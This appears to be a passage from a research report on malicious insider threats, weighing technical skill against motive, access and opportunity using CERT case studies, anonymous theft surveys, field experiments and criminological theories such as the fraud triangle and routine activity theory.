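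Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, almost 28 months after that first contribution. It would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. Tan hid part of it among test files that nobody was likely to read closely. The backdoor reached test versions of several Linux systems, and a developer named Andres Freund discovered it about five weeks after its release. Freund (2024) explained in his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that he had looked into the program because logins were using an unusual amount of processing power.

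Nobody has publicly established who Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or a group. Whoever it was had the skill to write a backdoor beyond most programmers' ability, but still needed an insider's access to put it into the official software. Getting that access took about 14 months of patient work and some manipulation.

Tan also used technical skill to gain access, earning trust partly by writing good code. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), an analysis of the attack from a software engineering perspective, points out that a malicious contributor of this kind is hard to tell apart from a well-meaning enthusiast. Since Tan's access depended partly on skill, treating the two as independent would understate how much skill mattered.

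The case also suggests where a lack of skill could be holding insiders back. A maintainer who already has permission to change widely used software would not need to earn trust first. If they also had a motive, they would only need the skill to write and hide the backdoor. For a rare, very damaging attack of this kind, *s*, the share of people with access and motive who have enough skill, could be low even if it is close to 100% for deleting files.

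### Delay, scale, concealment and reach

Skill made the clearest difference when it let insiders delay an attack until after they had left. Six of the 15 insiders in the CERT collection of programming cases used logic bombs. Someone who expects to be fired can plant one while their account still works and needs no access when it goes off. One programmer used his boss's computer and username to add two lines to his employer's main product. The lines stayed inactive until at least five months after he resigned, then began inserting stray letters into customers' communications. A secret account also lets an insider attack after leaving and takes less skill, but it fails if the employer finds and closes it first.

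Skill can also greatly increase the damage, though only on systems the insider can reach. A consultant who had worked for an internet provider used administrator passwords to get into the wireless equipment of 110 customers and reprogram it, which cut off their connections. His technical knowledge let him do this in a way that made repairs harder, so the provider had to send technicians to customers' premises over three weeks.

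The link between skill and total losses is weaker. Keeney and colleagues describe an administrator at a defence manufacturer whose logic bomb deleted the only remaining copy of the software that ran its production. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. The loss was so large because he had first gathered the software in one place and bullied a colleague into handing over the only backups. Otherwise, the same code would have caused only an interruption. The sabotage study doesn't break down losses by method, but 42% of the organisations lost $20,000 or less.

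Skill was less useful for hiding who was responsible. In 76% of the sabotage cases, the insider tried to conceal their identity, their actions or both, for example by deleting logs or faking their computer's address. Even so, system logs helped to identify the insider in 70% of cases. One programmer at a credit service firm wrote code that damaged more than 50,000 debtors' accounts. He designed it to erase itself and deleted the logs of his own activity, but investigators still found evidence of what he had done. These figures include only people who got caught, so they can't be used to estimate how often concealment works. But sabotage is hard to hide because something usually stops working. The manager who disabled the alert went undetected for longer partly because his fraud didn't stop anything from working.

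Using skill to get beyond one's own permissions was rarer in the programming cases, but it is where skill comes closest to replacing access. Cappelli and colleagues describe a university student who decrypted a password file on a departmental computer and got into his professor's account. He installed a program that tricked the professor into entering the password for the university's administrative system, which was on a separate network, and could then change his own grades. He had started with a student's permissions and had no open administrator's account to use. Only two of the 15 cases mainly involved capturing other people's passwords, and the insider in the second was an IT manager who already had considerable access.

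## Can caught insiders tell us about the rest?

Most of the insiders in CERT's case files needed little technical skill. That alone doesn't rule out skill as the bottleneck, because the files cover only people who attacked, whose employers found out, and whose cases then reached the police, a court or the press. Skilled insiders may go unnoticed more often than clumsy ones, and employers may keep quiet about some attacks. The files also leave out people who wanted to attack but didn't know how, since there was no attack to record.

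### If skilled insiders escape more often

The Software Engineering Institute warns in its 2019 slides that its statistics leave out insiders who were never detected. If those insiders were mostly skilled, the statistics understate how often attacks require skill. A short calculation shows roughly how large the error could be.

CERT's 2008 count found 15 programming cases among roughly 200, which leaves 185 others. Suppose employers catch programming attacks only half as often as other attacks. Each recorded programming case then stands for two real ones, relative to the rest, so there are 30 for every 185 others, or 14% of the total. More generally, if *r* is the chance of catching a programming attack divided by the chance of catching any other kind, then

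*true share = (15/r) ÷ (15/r + 185)*

| Chance of catching a programming attack, relative to others | True share of attacks that use programming |
|---|---|
| Twice as high | 4% |
| The same | 7.5% |
| Half | 14% |
| One fifth | 29% |
| About one twelfth | 50% |

*Programmers as Malicious Insiders* (Collins, Cappelli and colleagues, 2013) updated the count when the database had passed 700 cases, and found 49, or about 7%, that involved programming. With this figure, the same calculations give 13% and 27%, and programming would be involved in half of all attacks if the relative chance of being caught were about one thirteenth. The larger sample reduces chance error but not bias, because the additional cases also came from insiders who got caught.

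So programming could be typical of insider attacks only if employers missed attacks that used it far more often than they missed other attacks. For broader measures of skill, a much smaller difference in detection would be enough. In the sabotage study, 39% of the insiders used at least one relatively sophisticated method. If employers caught such insiders about two thirds as often as other saboteurs, these insiders would make up about half of all saboteurs, caught and uncaught.

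Nobody has measured *r*, and the cases point both ways. The currency trader who wrote his bank's trade-recording software made it nearly impossible for auditors to detect his illegal trades, according to Randazzo and colleagues. (The auditors became suspicious anyway, but they worked under the trader's own supervisor, and the instruction came back to stop raising concerns in case he quit.)

In one of the cases added in 2013, a day trader with a programming background and the head of a trading department wrote a program that collected unpublished press releases from a news distribution service. They obtained more than 350 and made over $7 million by trading on them. The program didn't disrupt anything, but the distributor's technical staff noticed unusual trading the day before a merger announcement. Smaller trades might never have drawn attention.

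But simple attacks can be just as hard to detect. Security software mostly looks for rule-breaking, such as attempts to open a forbidden folder. Caputo, Stephens and colleagues (2009) point out in *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* that an insider who collects files they are allowed to read breaks none of those rules. CERT's Dawn Cappelli says in CRN's *CERT: Insider Threats Can Have Costly Security Consequences* that people who copy their own project's files to a USB drive probably won't get caught. For this kind of theft, *r* could be above one, and the case files would then overstate the role of skill.

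How an attack is discovered seems to depend more on the type of attack than on the attacker's skill. Keeney and colleagues found that most victims of sabotage noticed only when a system misbehaved or stopped working, which can happen whether the attacker wrote a logic bomb or typed a delete command. Discovering an attack doesn't always reveal who did it. One laid-off application developer used a former colleague's password to deface his old employer's website, and the first investigation failed to identify him. Six weeks later he reset the network's passwords and falsified 4,000 pricing records, and this time investigators identified him. If he had stopped after the first attack, which took little skill, it might have stayed unsolved.

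Fraud usually came to light through audits, customer complaints or suspicious colleagues. Cummings and colleagues found that audits exposed 41% of the frauds they studied, while software was known to have helped detect only 6%. An auditor looking for missing money may find it without knowing how the thief took it. A twelvefold difference in detection is therefore hard to believe for fraud, though a twofold one is quite possible.

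### What employers keep to themselves

An insider attack enters the files only if somebody detects and reports it, and for many of the cases a prosecutor also had to take it up. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased their sample, in which all but one of the 67 insider cases ended in a finding of guilt. They say many insiders never face prosecution because the cases are difficult, small losses don't justify the cost, sentences are often mild, and publicity can hurt the victim. Randazzo and colleagues add that a company may fear legal liability, and Keeney and colleagues add that it may lack evidence.

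One case in the sabotage study nearly disappeared this way. A city government employee who had missed a promotion to finance director deleted files from his own computer and a colleague's the day before the new director took office. An investigation identified him, but nobody filed charges, and the city let him resign.

Small businesses seem to report very little employee theft. BenefitsPRO (2015) describes a University of Cincinnati survey in which 64% of small businesses had experienced theft by employees, and only 16% of those owners had told the police. Colleagues often don't report insiders either. *Economic Espionage* is a behavioural study of how employees respond to signs of an insider threat, by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works mainly for the US government. Employees in the study reported no more than 39% of incidents. This matters because in the 2013 collection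 of programming cases, other employees detected the insider more often than anyone else did.

Low reporting distorts the share of skilled attacks in the database only if reporting depends on skill, or on something correlated with skill. If employers reported 16% of skilled attacks and 16% of the rest, the database would be small but its proportions would be right.

The size of the loss is the most likely link between an insider's technical skill and the chance of prosecution. Cummings and colleagues suggest that victims are more willing to work with the police when the damage is large and they have a real chance of recovering money. If programming skill lets insiders do more damage, programmers would be overrepresented in prosecuted cases. But a sophisticated attack may also be harder to prove in court and more embarrassing for the victim to admit, which would reduce their share.

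The ratio *r* can account for all of this if it is based on the chance that an attack enters the database, rather than just the chance that an employer notices it. Suppose employers notice programming attacks half as often as other attacks but are twice as likely to report the ones they notice to the police. The two biases then cancel, and the recorded 7.5% is correct.

### People who never attacked

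Even with better detection and complete reporting, records of insider attacks would still omit everyone who was stopped by a lack of skill. Those people matter most for judging whether skill is the bottleneck.

Two hypothetical countries each have 200 recorded insider attacks, 15 of them involving programming. In both, every attacker gets caught and every employer reports. In the first country, nobody else wanted to attack. In the second, another 800 employees had a motive, access and an opportunity, but gave up because they couldn't write the code their attacks required. The two databases are identical, but *s*, the share of people with motive, access and opportunity who also have enough skill, is 100% in the first country and 20% in the second. Perfect technical help would add no attacks in the first country and could multiply them by five in the second.

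A correction like the one for detection can't fix this, because it scales up cases that are in the files, and the 800 people aren't in them. Everyone who carried out an attack had enough skill for that attack, so *s* would be 100% in a file of successful attackers, whatever the true figure was.

The simple attacks in the files are similarly ambiguous. Someone who copied a customer list may have settled for that because they didn't know how to destroy the database.

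To learn whether smoking contributes to lung cancer, medical researchers compare patients with similar people who don't have the disease. For insider attacks, the comparison group would be employees who had the same motive, access and opportunity as the attackers but did not attack. If they had much less technical skill than the attackers, that would suggest a lack of skill was holding them back.

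CERT's case studies have no comparison group of people who did not attack. Cummings and colleagues say it is difficult to get separate samples of people with similar risk characteristics who do and do not attack, so they looked for patterns among known attackers. Employers have no list of people who seriously considered sabotage. Many of those people will have held back because of conscience or fear, so a researcher would also have to find out what stopped them.

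### Failed attempts and anonymous surveys

Failed attempts are the closest thing in the existing files to attacks that a lack of skill prevented. Of the 15 programming cases from 2008, only the administrator's birthday logic bomb, which contained an error, clearly failed for lack of skill. Another contractor planted logic bombs on five servers. Three went off, but a system administrator limited the damage by finding the code in time to save the other two.

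One failure in 15 is a low rate, but it covers only people who got as far as installing something. An employee who spends an evening reading about scripts and gives up leaves at most a search history. Counts of failed attempts would be more useful if employers also recorded these early efforts and why each one failed.

Surveys can reach people who were never caught. Clark and Hollinger (1981), in *Theft by Employees in Work Organizations*, sent anonymous questionnaires to random samples of staff at 47 American retailers, hospitals and electronics manufacturers, and 9,175 people answered. In a 1983 summary published by the National Institute of Justice, they explain that they didn't want to rely on workers caught stealing, "an extremely skewed sub-sample" of all thieves.

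About a third of the respondents admitted taking company property in the past year. Most of the theft was petty. 29% of retail staff had misused their employee discount and 27% of hospital staff had taken supplies such as linen or bandages, but only about 3% of retail staff had taken money. Staff who had the most access to the property and knew the most about it reported the most theft. The best predictor of theft was whether people thought they would get caught.

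The survey's response rate was 54%, partly because many people on the mailing lists had already left their jobs. Clark and Hollinger estimate that 65% to 70% of those still employed replied. None of the thefts they asked about required programming, but they chose which thefts to include in the late 1970s, so we can't learn much about code from the survey.

The survey's design is more useful here than its findings, because the two thirds who admitted no theft answered the same questions as the rest and so provide a comparison group. A modern version could ask people who admit no theft whether they have ever wanted to harm their employer and, if so, whether conscience, fear, lack of access or not knowing how stopped them.

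People may not answer such questions truthfully, even anonymously. *Base Rate for Employee Theft* (Wimbush and Dalton, 1997) used two methods that prevent the researcher from knowing which people admitted to theft. In a simple version of one method, randomised response, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 75% say "yes", about 50 points come from the coin and the other 25 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 50%.

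The other method, the unmatched count, gives two random groups the same list of harmless statements, with one sensitive statement added for the second group. People report only how many statements apply to them, and the difference between the groups' averages gives the rate for the sensitive statement. Among staff with access to cash or goods, both methods gave theft rates of over 50%, depending on how much theft counts as trivial.

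These methods work much better for common behaviour than for rare behaviour, because the coin adds noise. With 9,175 respondents, the coin-toss version has a margin of error of about two percentage points. That is fine for a theft rate of 50%, but useless if only 1% of staff have wanted to sabotage a server. Cutting the margin to 0.2 points would take about a million respondents.

Cifas' *One in eight workers (13%) admit to selling company logins* (2026) misstates its survey result in its title. The 13% includes both people who had sold their login to a former colleague in the past year and people who knew someone who had, so it is a poor measure of how many had sold one. If only 1% had, and each respondent would have known about a sale by any of 13 colleagues, about 13% would still have answered "yes". Infosecurity Magazine's *One in Eight Workers Has Sold Their Corporate Logins*, which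 reports a sample of 2,000 UK employees of large companies, repeats the mistake in its headline.

### Giving employees a motive

Researchers can assign people a malicious motive in an experiment instead of searching for people who secretly have one. Caputo and colleagues recruited 61 MITRE employees, including administrative, technical and managerial staff, and randomly assigned each a malicious or benign role. All participants were told to imagine that they were short of money. In the malicious role, they had accepted a better-paid job that required them to bring inside information about a sensitive contract. In the benign role, they were researching a topic for an important team and would earn a promotion if they did it well.

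Participants had 10 hours over seven days to gather information on a monitored laptop and hand it over on a CD. They believed they were testing software that blocks keystroke loggers. The person running the sessions didn't know the study's purpose either, so couldn't give it away.

In *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009), the malicious group tended to grab whatever they could find. They delivered 375 megabytes on average, against 69 for the benign group, who spent more time selecting and organising. The malicious group also split the work into more sessions and opened search engines' stored copies of pages, apparently to avoid the monitoring. Neither technique is advanced, and the task required only searching, downloading and copying. Caputo, Maloof and Stephens call the results preliminary.

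Cummings and colleagues say this work supplied the control group that insider research had lacked. But the two groups differed in intent, and testing whether skill is the bottleneck requires comparing people who have the same motive and access but differ in skill.

MITRE came closer to this in 2021, with 150 employees on a live company network. *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes a benign group, a malicious group, and a "super malicious" group that had the same task as the malicious one but deep expertise in cyber attack and defence. All three had to find sensitive information, collect it and get it out without being caught. The overview focuses on the warning signs they left, and reports that software for spotting unusual behaviour or blocking data leaks was not helpful. It gives no success or detection rates for each group, so it doesn't show how much the expertise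 helped.

If everyone in a group has the motive and the access, the share who succeed without help is a direct estimate of *s* for that task. But the estimate would come from volunteers who risk nothing, and people with a real grievance may be more determined or more frightened.

### What the case files can still establish

Many harmful insider attacks need no coding, and that is true however many skilled insiders were never caught. Bank employees stole large sums with commands they used every day, and a general manager copied exploits worth millions onto a portable drive.

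Proportions are less certain. Programming was probably involved in a minority of attacks, since the recorded cases would have to be very biased to hide a majority, but the true share could easily be two or three times the recorded one. For sabotage, we can't even tell from the files whether most attackers used sophisticated methods.

The databases cannot by themselves show how many attacks a lack of skill prevented, even with thousands more cases collected in the same way. It probably prevented almost no attacks that involved changing a customer's address and ordering a new card. It could have prevented many that involved hiding a backdoor in widely used software, but the case files would look the same whether or not it had.

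## What moves an insider to attack?

A lack of skill can only hold back people who already want to attack. In the case files, most saboteurs wanted revenge for something at work, and most of the insiders in the banking study wanted money. Many employees who never harm anyone have had the same motives, so researchers still can't reliably predict who will attack. But the way an employer treats its staff can change how much they steal, and criminals have found that they can pay employees to act for them.

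### Revenge, money and loyalty

A specific event or series of events triggered the attack in 92% of the sabotage cases that Keeney and colleagues studied. The trigger was the end of the insider's job in 47% of cases, a dispute with a current or former employer in 20%, and a demotion or transfer in 13%. Before the attack, 85% of the insiders held a grievance, nearly always about work. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of incidents, though in 57% the insider had more than one motive.

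Some saboteurs acted within hours. One company asked a graphic artist to create its website, and a few months later the president told him that the company planned to suspend him for absenteeism. Later that day he logged in remotely, deleted information from the site and added his own text and images. Someone acting that quickly can use only the skills they already have. But 62% of the saboteurs planned ahead, which could have given them time to learn new skills or find help.

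In the banking study, Randazzo and colleagues found that 81% of the insiders were after money. CU Times recounts the study's opening case in *Greed Most Common Reason for Insider Crimes in Financial Services* (2004). Two credit union employees whose job included updating credit reports began changing them for payment in the autumn of 1996, and the fraud cost more than $215,000.

People who steal information seem to have more varied motives than saboteurs. Moore and colleagues mention financial trouble, greed, revenge, seeking a business advantage and wanting to impress a new employer. The contrast is partly due to how the studies selected cases, because Keeney and colleagues left out insiders who were mainly after money.

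Grievances show up much less often in CERT's wider collection of cases. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 insiders, mostly from US federal criminal cases. Only 51 (4.6%) showed signs of being disgruntled, and two thirds of those committed sabotage. The true share is probably higher, since courts have little reason to record how a fraud defendant felt about a manager. Still, anger at an employer seems to explain sabotage better than it explains insider attacks in general.

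Spies have a different mix of motives. PERSEREC, a US defence department research centre, keeps a database of Americans who committed espionage or related offences. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) compares 209 of them according to when they began offending. "Divided loyalties" here means putting another country or cause before the United States, and "ingratiation" means wanting to please someone.

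| Only or main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Part of the recent rise in divided loyalties comes from a broader definition of espionage, which now includes leaks, economic espionage and breaches of export controls. The percentages also make motives look simpler than they were. Of the 67 people who began espionage since 1990, 45 had more than one motive, and Herbig calls any ranking of a person's motives subjective and inexact. The only evidence of some spies' motives is their own later account, which tends to be favorable to them.

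### Most insiders turn after they join

In 2013 the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) published a study of insider cases that distinguished people who decided to attack after taking the job from people who took the job in order to attack. CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority, uses the study in *Understanding insider threats* to warn employers about staff who join without malicious intent but whose loyalties later change. Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *I'm Sorry Dave* that most known insiders turned after joining.

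Some insiders are infiltrators, such as whoever was behind the XZ Utils backdoor and the North Korean IT workers who get remote jobs under false identities. Infiltrators can choose a target that suits their skills or train for the attack. Most other insiders develop a motive after they already have access, and must rely on whatever skills they happen to have at the time.

This also limits what an employer can learn from vetting. Band, Cappelli and colleagues (2006) point out in *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* that FBI agent Robert Hanssen began spying for Moscow three years after his background investigation. US Navy analyst Jonathan Pollard began spying for Israel five years after investigators re-examined him.

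### The critical path

The best-known account of how an employee becomes an attacker is the "critical path", which Shaw and Sellers (2015) set out in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*. Its four elements build on one another.

The path starts with personal predispositions, such as a drinking problem, difficulty getting on with other people, a history of breaking rules, or ties to a criminal or rival group. Stress, perhaps from work, debt or a family tragedy, then puts pressure on these weaknesses. Next comes behaviour that worries colleagues, such as arguments, absences or security violations. Finally, the organisation either ignores the behaviour or handles it so harshly that it makes matters worse.

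One company dismissed its chief information officer for using his position to monitor executives' communications. Several years later he hacked into the company. After getting caught, he said he had attacked because security staff had humiliated him by treating him abruptly, rudely and angrily.

According to the model, risk rises as these factors accumulate, in roughly this order, and good management can take someone off the path. Skill comes near the end, where Shaw and Sellers list acquiring resources or skills among the preparations for an attack, alongside research and rehearsal. On this account, an employee who lacks a necessary skill but has a strong motive may learn it.

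Some of the supporting evidence is shaky. Shaw and Sellers write that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage against critical infrastructure systems, but in the study by Keeney and colleagues, employers had fired or laid off only about a third of the saboteurs.

### How a grievance grows

CERT's MERIT model (Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat) focuses on sabotage. Moore and colleagues built it from 30 of the sabotage cases, using a method that traces how causes feed back on one another.

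An insider attack begins with an employee who expects something, such as a free hand in running the network or a good bonus. Under lax managers, an employee who gets it comes to expect more. Then the employee loses it, perhaps because a new supervisor enforces rules that everyone had ignored, or because the company has a bad year and cuts bonuses. The employee becomes disgruntled and starts arriving late or quarrelling with colleagues.

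The manager may respond with a reprimand, a demotion or reduced access to the system. This sometimes stops the bad behaviour, but it can also deepen the grievance and lead to more bad behaviour. The outcome depends largely on the employee's personality. As the anger grows, the employee may begin technical preparations, such as setting up a secret account. Each hidden route into the system makes the next step easier to conceal, which may embolden a cautious person to continue.

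Managers who trust their staff may monitor them less and so notice fewer warning signs, which seems to confirm that the trust was justified.

One of the sabotage cases fits the pattern well. A technician who disliked his job warned his employer by email that he would troubleshoot modems "with very little effort and no attention to detail", and told a colleague that he might end up "pummeling" the company's owner. After he resigned, the owner let him keep his email access as a paying customer. Several weeks later, he used bogus accounts he had created to change all the administrative passwords and delete the entire billing system. He had told a relative and a former colleague that he intended to harm the company.

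MERIT is more useful for explaining how a case developed than for forecasting the next one. Moore and colleagues say that comparisons of case studies can't be generalised with confidence, and that they had little case data on whether their proposed remedies, such as staff counselling, would work. Band and colleagues extended the approach to spies and found six features that spies and saboteurs shared, including stressful events and rule violations that the employer missed. They call their models descriptive rather than predictive, and recommend measuring how common these risk factors are relative to actual attacks.

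### Most aggrieved employees never attack

All 30 saboteurs in the MERIT cases had an unmet expectation. But Moore and colleagues count a disappointing bonus, a missed promotion and new limits on internet use as unmet expectations, and most people who have worked for a few years could name one. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave a foreign government protected information. A poor performance review or a stressful workplace counted as a bad experience.

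Suppose that 10 people in an organisation of 10,000 will commit sabotage this year, and that half of all staff have a grievance. If 85% of saboteurs have a grievance, as in the 2005 study, then eight or nine of the 10 are among the 5,000 aggrieved staff. The other 4,991 or so aggrieved staff will not commit sabotage. Knowing that someone has a grievance raises their estimated risk from 10 in 10,000 to 17 in 10,000, which is still too low to justify suspicion.

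Even a much better test would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a questionnaire identifies nine of the 10 future saboteurs and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 509 people, and about 500 of them would be innocent. The real rate of sabotage is unknown, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls malicious insider activity "relatively rare" in *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders*. The rarer sabotage is, the larger the share of flagged people who are innocent.

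The US defence department has nevertheless asked PERSEREC to study whether it could screen job applicants for the predispositions on the critical path. Shaw and Sellers write that only a small minority of people with them go on to attack. They say the science of judging such risks is in its infancy and its ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established".

System administrators generally have the access and ability to delete important files, and many must have had a bad review or a small bonus. If sabotage by administrators is as rare as it appears from these numbers, something other than skill is stopping nearly all of them. It could be conscience, fear of getting caught, or a grievance too mild to act on. We can't tell whether the same is true of staff who don't know how to do serious damage, because the case files don't include them.

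### A pay cut at three factories

Case studies of attackers can't show that grievances cause attacks because they lack a comparison group. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) came much closer to showing causation by measuring theft before, during and after a pay cut.

A manufacturing company that had lost two large contracts cut pay by 15% for 10 weeks at two of its plants to avoid layoffs. A third plant, unaffected by the lost contracts, kept its normal pay and served as a control. Greenberg arranged for the two plants with pay cuts to receive very different explanations, which he assigned at random.

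At one plant, the company president held a meeting of about 90 minutes. He showed charts of the company's finances, said the cut would apply to everyone including himself, and repeatedly expressed regret. He spent about an hour answering questions. At the other plant, a vice president spoke for 15 minutes, blamed the cut on the lost contracts, did not apologize, and left time for "one or two questions" before a flight.

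Every week, staff from headquarters who did not know what Greenberg expected to find measured how much stock had disappeared without a known reason such as waste or sales. Theft was significantly higher at the plants where pay had fallen, but a good explanation for the cut reduced the effect. It seems to have reduced resignations too. During the cut, 12 of the 53 people at the plant with the poor explanation resigned, compared with one of the 64 at the plant with the good one. Before and after the cut, the control plant did not differ from the other two on any of the measures.

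Employees' access and skill stayed roughly the same after the pay cut, but theft still rose, so a lack of motive must have been preventing some theft before. This is the most direct evidence available that motive can be the bottleneck, at least for stealing tools and supplies from a factory.

The evidence about explanations is weaker because only one plant received each kind, so some other difference between the plants could have produced the gap. Stock counts also can't show whether a few people stole a lot or many stole a little.

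Later research mostly supports the idea that fairness matters. 1Cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft* summarises an experiment in which students did a task for pay. Those given a curt explanation of the pay rate were more likely to take extra money than those given a full one. CBIA's *Employees Might Cheat More for Less* describes another experiment, in which people scored their own answers and earned either 5 or 25 cents for each one they reported as correct. When everyone knew both rates, those on 5 cents cheated more often, although each lie earned them less.

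*Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey at 18 fast-food restaurants, reports more mixed results. The theft that employees observed was related to how fair they thought the company's procedures were and how wrong they thought stealing was. Unfair pay and job dissatisfaction did not help explain it.

All of this research concerns small thefts and minor cheating. Sabotaging an employer's servers carries a far greater risk of prison, so a grievance strong enough to make someone steal a wrench might be far too weak to make them attack.

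### When the motive comes from outside

Some insiders had no plan to attack until somebody offered them money. In 2025, criminals bribed customer support staff who worked for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Flashpoint's *Insider Threats* (2026), from a company that monitors criminal forums, doesn't name the exchange but describes what appears to be the same case. A contractor sold customer data to criminals and recruited colleagues into the scheme. It exposed the data of 69,000 customers, and 300 employees lost their jobs. (That may not be the number who took part, since a company can dismiss a whole team when it doesn't know whom to trust.)

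Support staff look up customers' records as part of their job, so they needed no programming to get the data. They didn't need a grievance either, because the buyers' payment gave them a motive. The buyers also supplied any skill needed to use the data. For example, a criminal who has a customer's name and account details can pose as the exchange and talk the customer into handing over money.

Phone companies face a similar problem, known as SIM swapping. A criminal gets an employee to move a victim's number to a SIM card the criminal controls, and then receives the victim's calls and texts, including security codes from banks. Moving the number is a routine account change for the employee. Flashpoint found more insider-related activity in telecommunications than in any other industry.

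Flashpoint counted 91,321 posts in 2025 in which people recruited insiders, offered their services as insiders or discussed such schemes. Its stated average of 1,162 posts a month fits not that total but the 12,783 posts it singled out as especially concerning, spread over about 11 months. Neither figure measures how many employees accepted an offer. Some posts will be scams or repeats, and Flashpoint sells protection against the threat it is counting.

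Court records give a better idea of how often outsiders are involved, at least in cases that reach prosecution. In the Software Engineering Institute's collection, outsiders recruited or induced 14% of the insiders, and 21% colluded with at least one outsider. Recruitment is more common in espionage. Herbig found that 40% of the Americans who began spying since 1990 were recruited and the rest volunteered. Foreign intelligence services brought in 60% of the recruits, and family or friends brought in the others.

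Recruiters often look for a need they can meet. Herbig describes how Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for China, befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who was thinking about retirement. Kuo paid for trips to Las Vegas, covered Bergersen's gambling and raised the prospect of a partnership in a consulting firm. He also let Bergersen believe the information was going to Taiwan. Bergersen once sat in a car outside a restaurant while Kuo copied parts of a classified report by hand. Blackmail seems to be much rarer than this sort of friendship. *Treason 101*, an older analysis of American spies, found that recruitment by coercion was rare. It also found that disgruntlement and revenge were far more common among volunteers than among recruits.

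Outsiders can also bring serious technical skill. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* treats insiders helping someone else break into the network as a separate category from sabotage and fraud. Martin and Mercer argue that the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile state.

In the simple model, a bribe raises the share of staff with a motive, and a skilled partner makes the insider's own ability almost irrelevant. For such attacks, *s* could be close to 100% without any help from AI. But a partner wants a share of the money or control over the target, and may later betray the insider to the police. An administrator who wants revenge on a former boss may have no use for a criminal gang, and would have to rely on their own skill or on help they could get without telling anyone.

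## How much do access and opportunity decide?

An employee who wants to steal still needs something within reach and a fair chance of getting away with it. When a telephone fundraising company seemed to stop checking some of its callers' work, many of them cheated more. Thefts by waiters fell when restaurants installed software that flagged them. Nobody's skills had changed in either case. Criminologists have argued since the 1950s that crime at work depends heavily on opportunity, and technical skill plays only a small part in most of their theories.

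An invented example makes the theories easier to compare. A clerk in a company's accounts office can both create and approve payments, and she has fallen behind on her mortgage. Using only forms she fills in every day, she adds a supplier that doesn't exist, enters her own bank details and approves a $2,000 payment for office supplies. She does the same every month after that.

### What imprisoned embezzlers said

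Cressey (1952), in *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory*, reports long interviews with about 125 inmates of three American prisons who had stolen money or property entrusted to them. He was testing a theory that people learn to commit crimes from other criminals, so he asked the prisoners where they had learned their methods.

The embezzlers Cressey studied had mostly picked up the skills they needed at work. Taking the money usually required no special technique, and they hid the theft with the same methods they used to do their jobs. All but one said that anyone in the same post could have done it just as easily. The exception claimed to have invented his method, but Cressey doubted this because people in similar jobs used it all over the United States. An experienced accountant said he had learned everything he needed in school, where the advanced courses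 taught students how to detect embezzlement.

Many of the prisoners thought their one advantage over other people was getting on well with whoever was supposed to check their work. Cressey doesn't count this as a skill, and it is closer to opportunity.

Cressey's final version of the theory, in the 1953 book *Other People's Money*, has three parts. The person has a financial problem they feel they can't share with anyone, realises they could secretly solve it by abusing their position, and finds an excuse, such as "I'm only borrowing the money". Later writers turned this into the "fraud triangle" of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation, which auditors still use. The clerk fits it if she hides her mortgage arrears from her family and tells herself she will pay the company back.

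Skill isn't one of the three elements of the fraud triangle, but Cressey's 1952 article lists "technical information and skill" as a necessary condition for embezzlement. Skill didn't distinguish embezzlers from their honest colleagues, because nobody could have held the job without it.

Cressey's prisoners had all been caught, and they had worked with paper ledgers. A more recent retest, *Looking Back at Other People's Money* (Klenowski and Copes, 2013), partly supports the theory. It found strong evidence that excuses matter, but secret financial problems seemed less important than they once were.

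### Targets, guardians and unlocked computers

In 1979 the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson tried to explain why crime in the United States had risen after the Second World War even though living conditions had improved. In their routine activity theory, a crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there to prevent it. More people were spending the day away from home, and their empty houses contained more valuables that a burglar could carry. Crime could therefore rise even if no more people were willing to commit it.

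In the clerk's case, the target is the company's bank account, which she can reach from her desk. The missing guardian is a second person who has to approve each payment. Cohen and Felson wrote that an offender must be able to carry out the crime as well as inclined to, but summaries usually shorten this to "motivated offender".

Ronald Clarke developed a more practical approach, situational crime prevention, in the 1980s. It focuses on the crime rather than the criminal, and involves changing the surroundings to make a particular crime harder or less attractive. *Overcoming the insider* (Willison and Siponen, 2009) applied it to computer crime by employees.

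The approach aims to increase the effort a crime takes, increase the risk, reduce the reward, reduce provocation and remove excuses. The clerk's employer could require a second approval, audit payments at random, cap the amount she can approve, treat her fairly over pay, and have her sign a statement each year that she has no interest in any supplier. Only the second approval makes the fraud harder to carry out, while the other measures change its risk, its reward or her reasons for committing it.

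Willison and Siponen discuss a real fraud much like the clerk's. A British council had divided its invoicing system so that no single employee's computer could do everything. One employee waited until everyone else had left the office, then used computers colleagues had left unlocked to set up a false customer account and authorise fictitious invoices. The council had separated the duties correctly, but the employee got round this without defeating any computer security. Screens that locked themselves after a few minutes would have made the fraud much harder.

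There is less evidence about whether such measures change what employees do. The *motivation and opportunity based model* combines situational prevention with a theory about people's social ties. In its own test, increasing effort and risk, reducing rewards and removing excuses were each associated with more negative attitudes towards misbehaviour, although people sometimes misbehave despite disapproving of it.

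### What "capability" means

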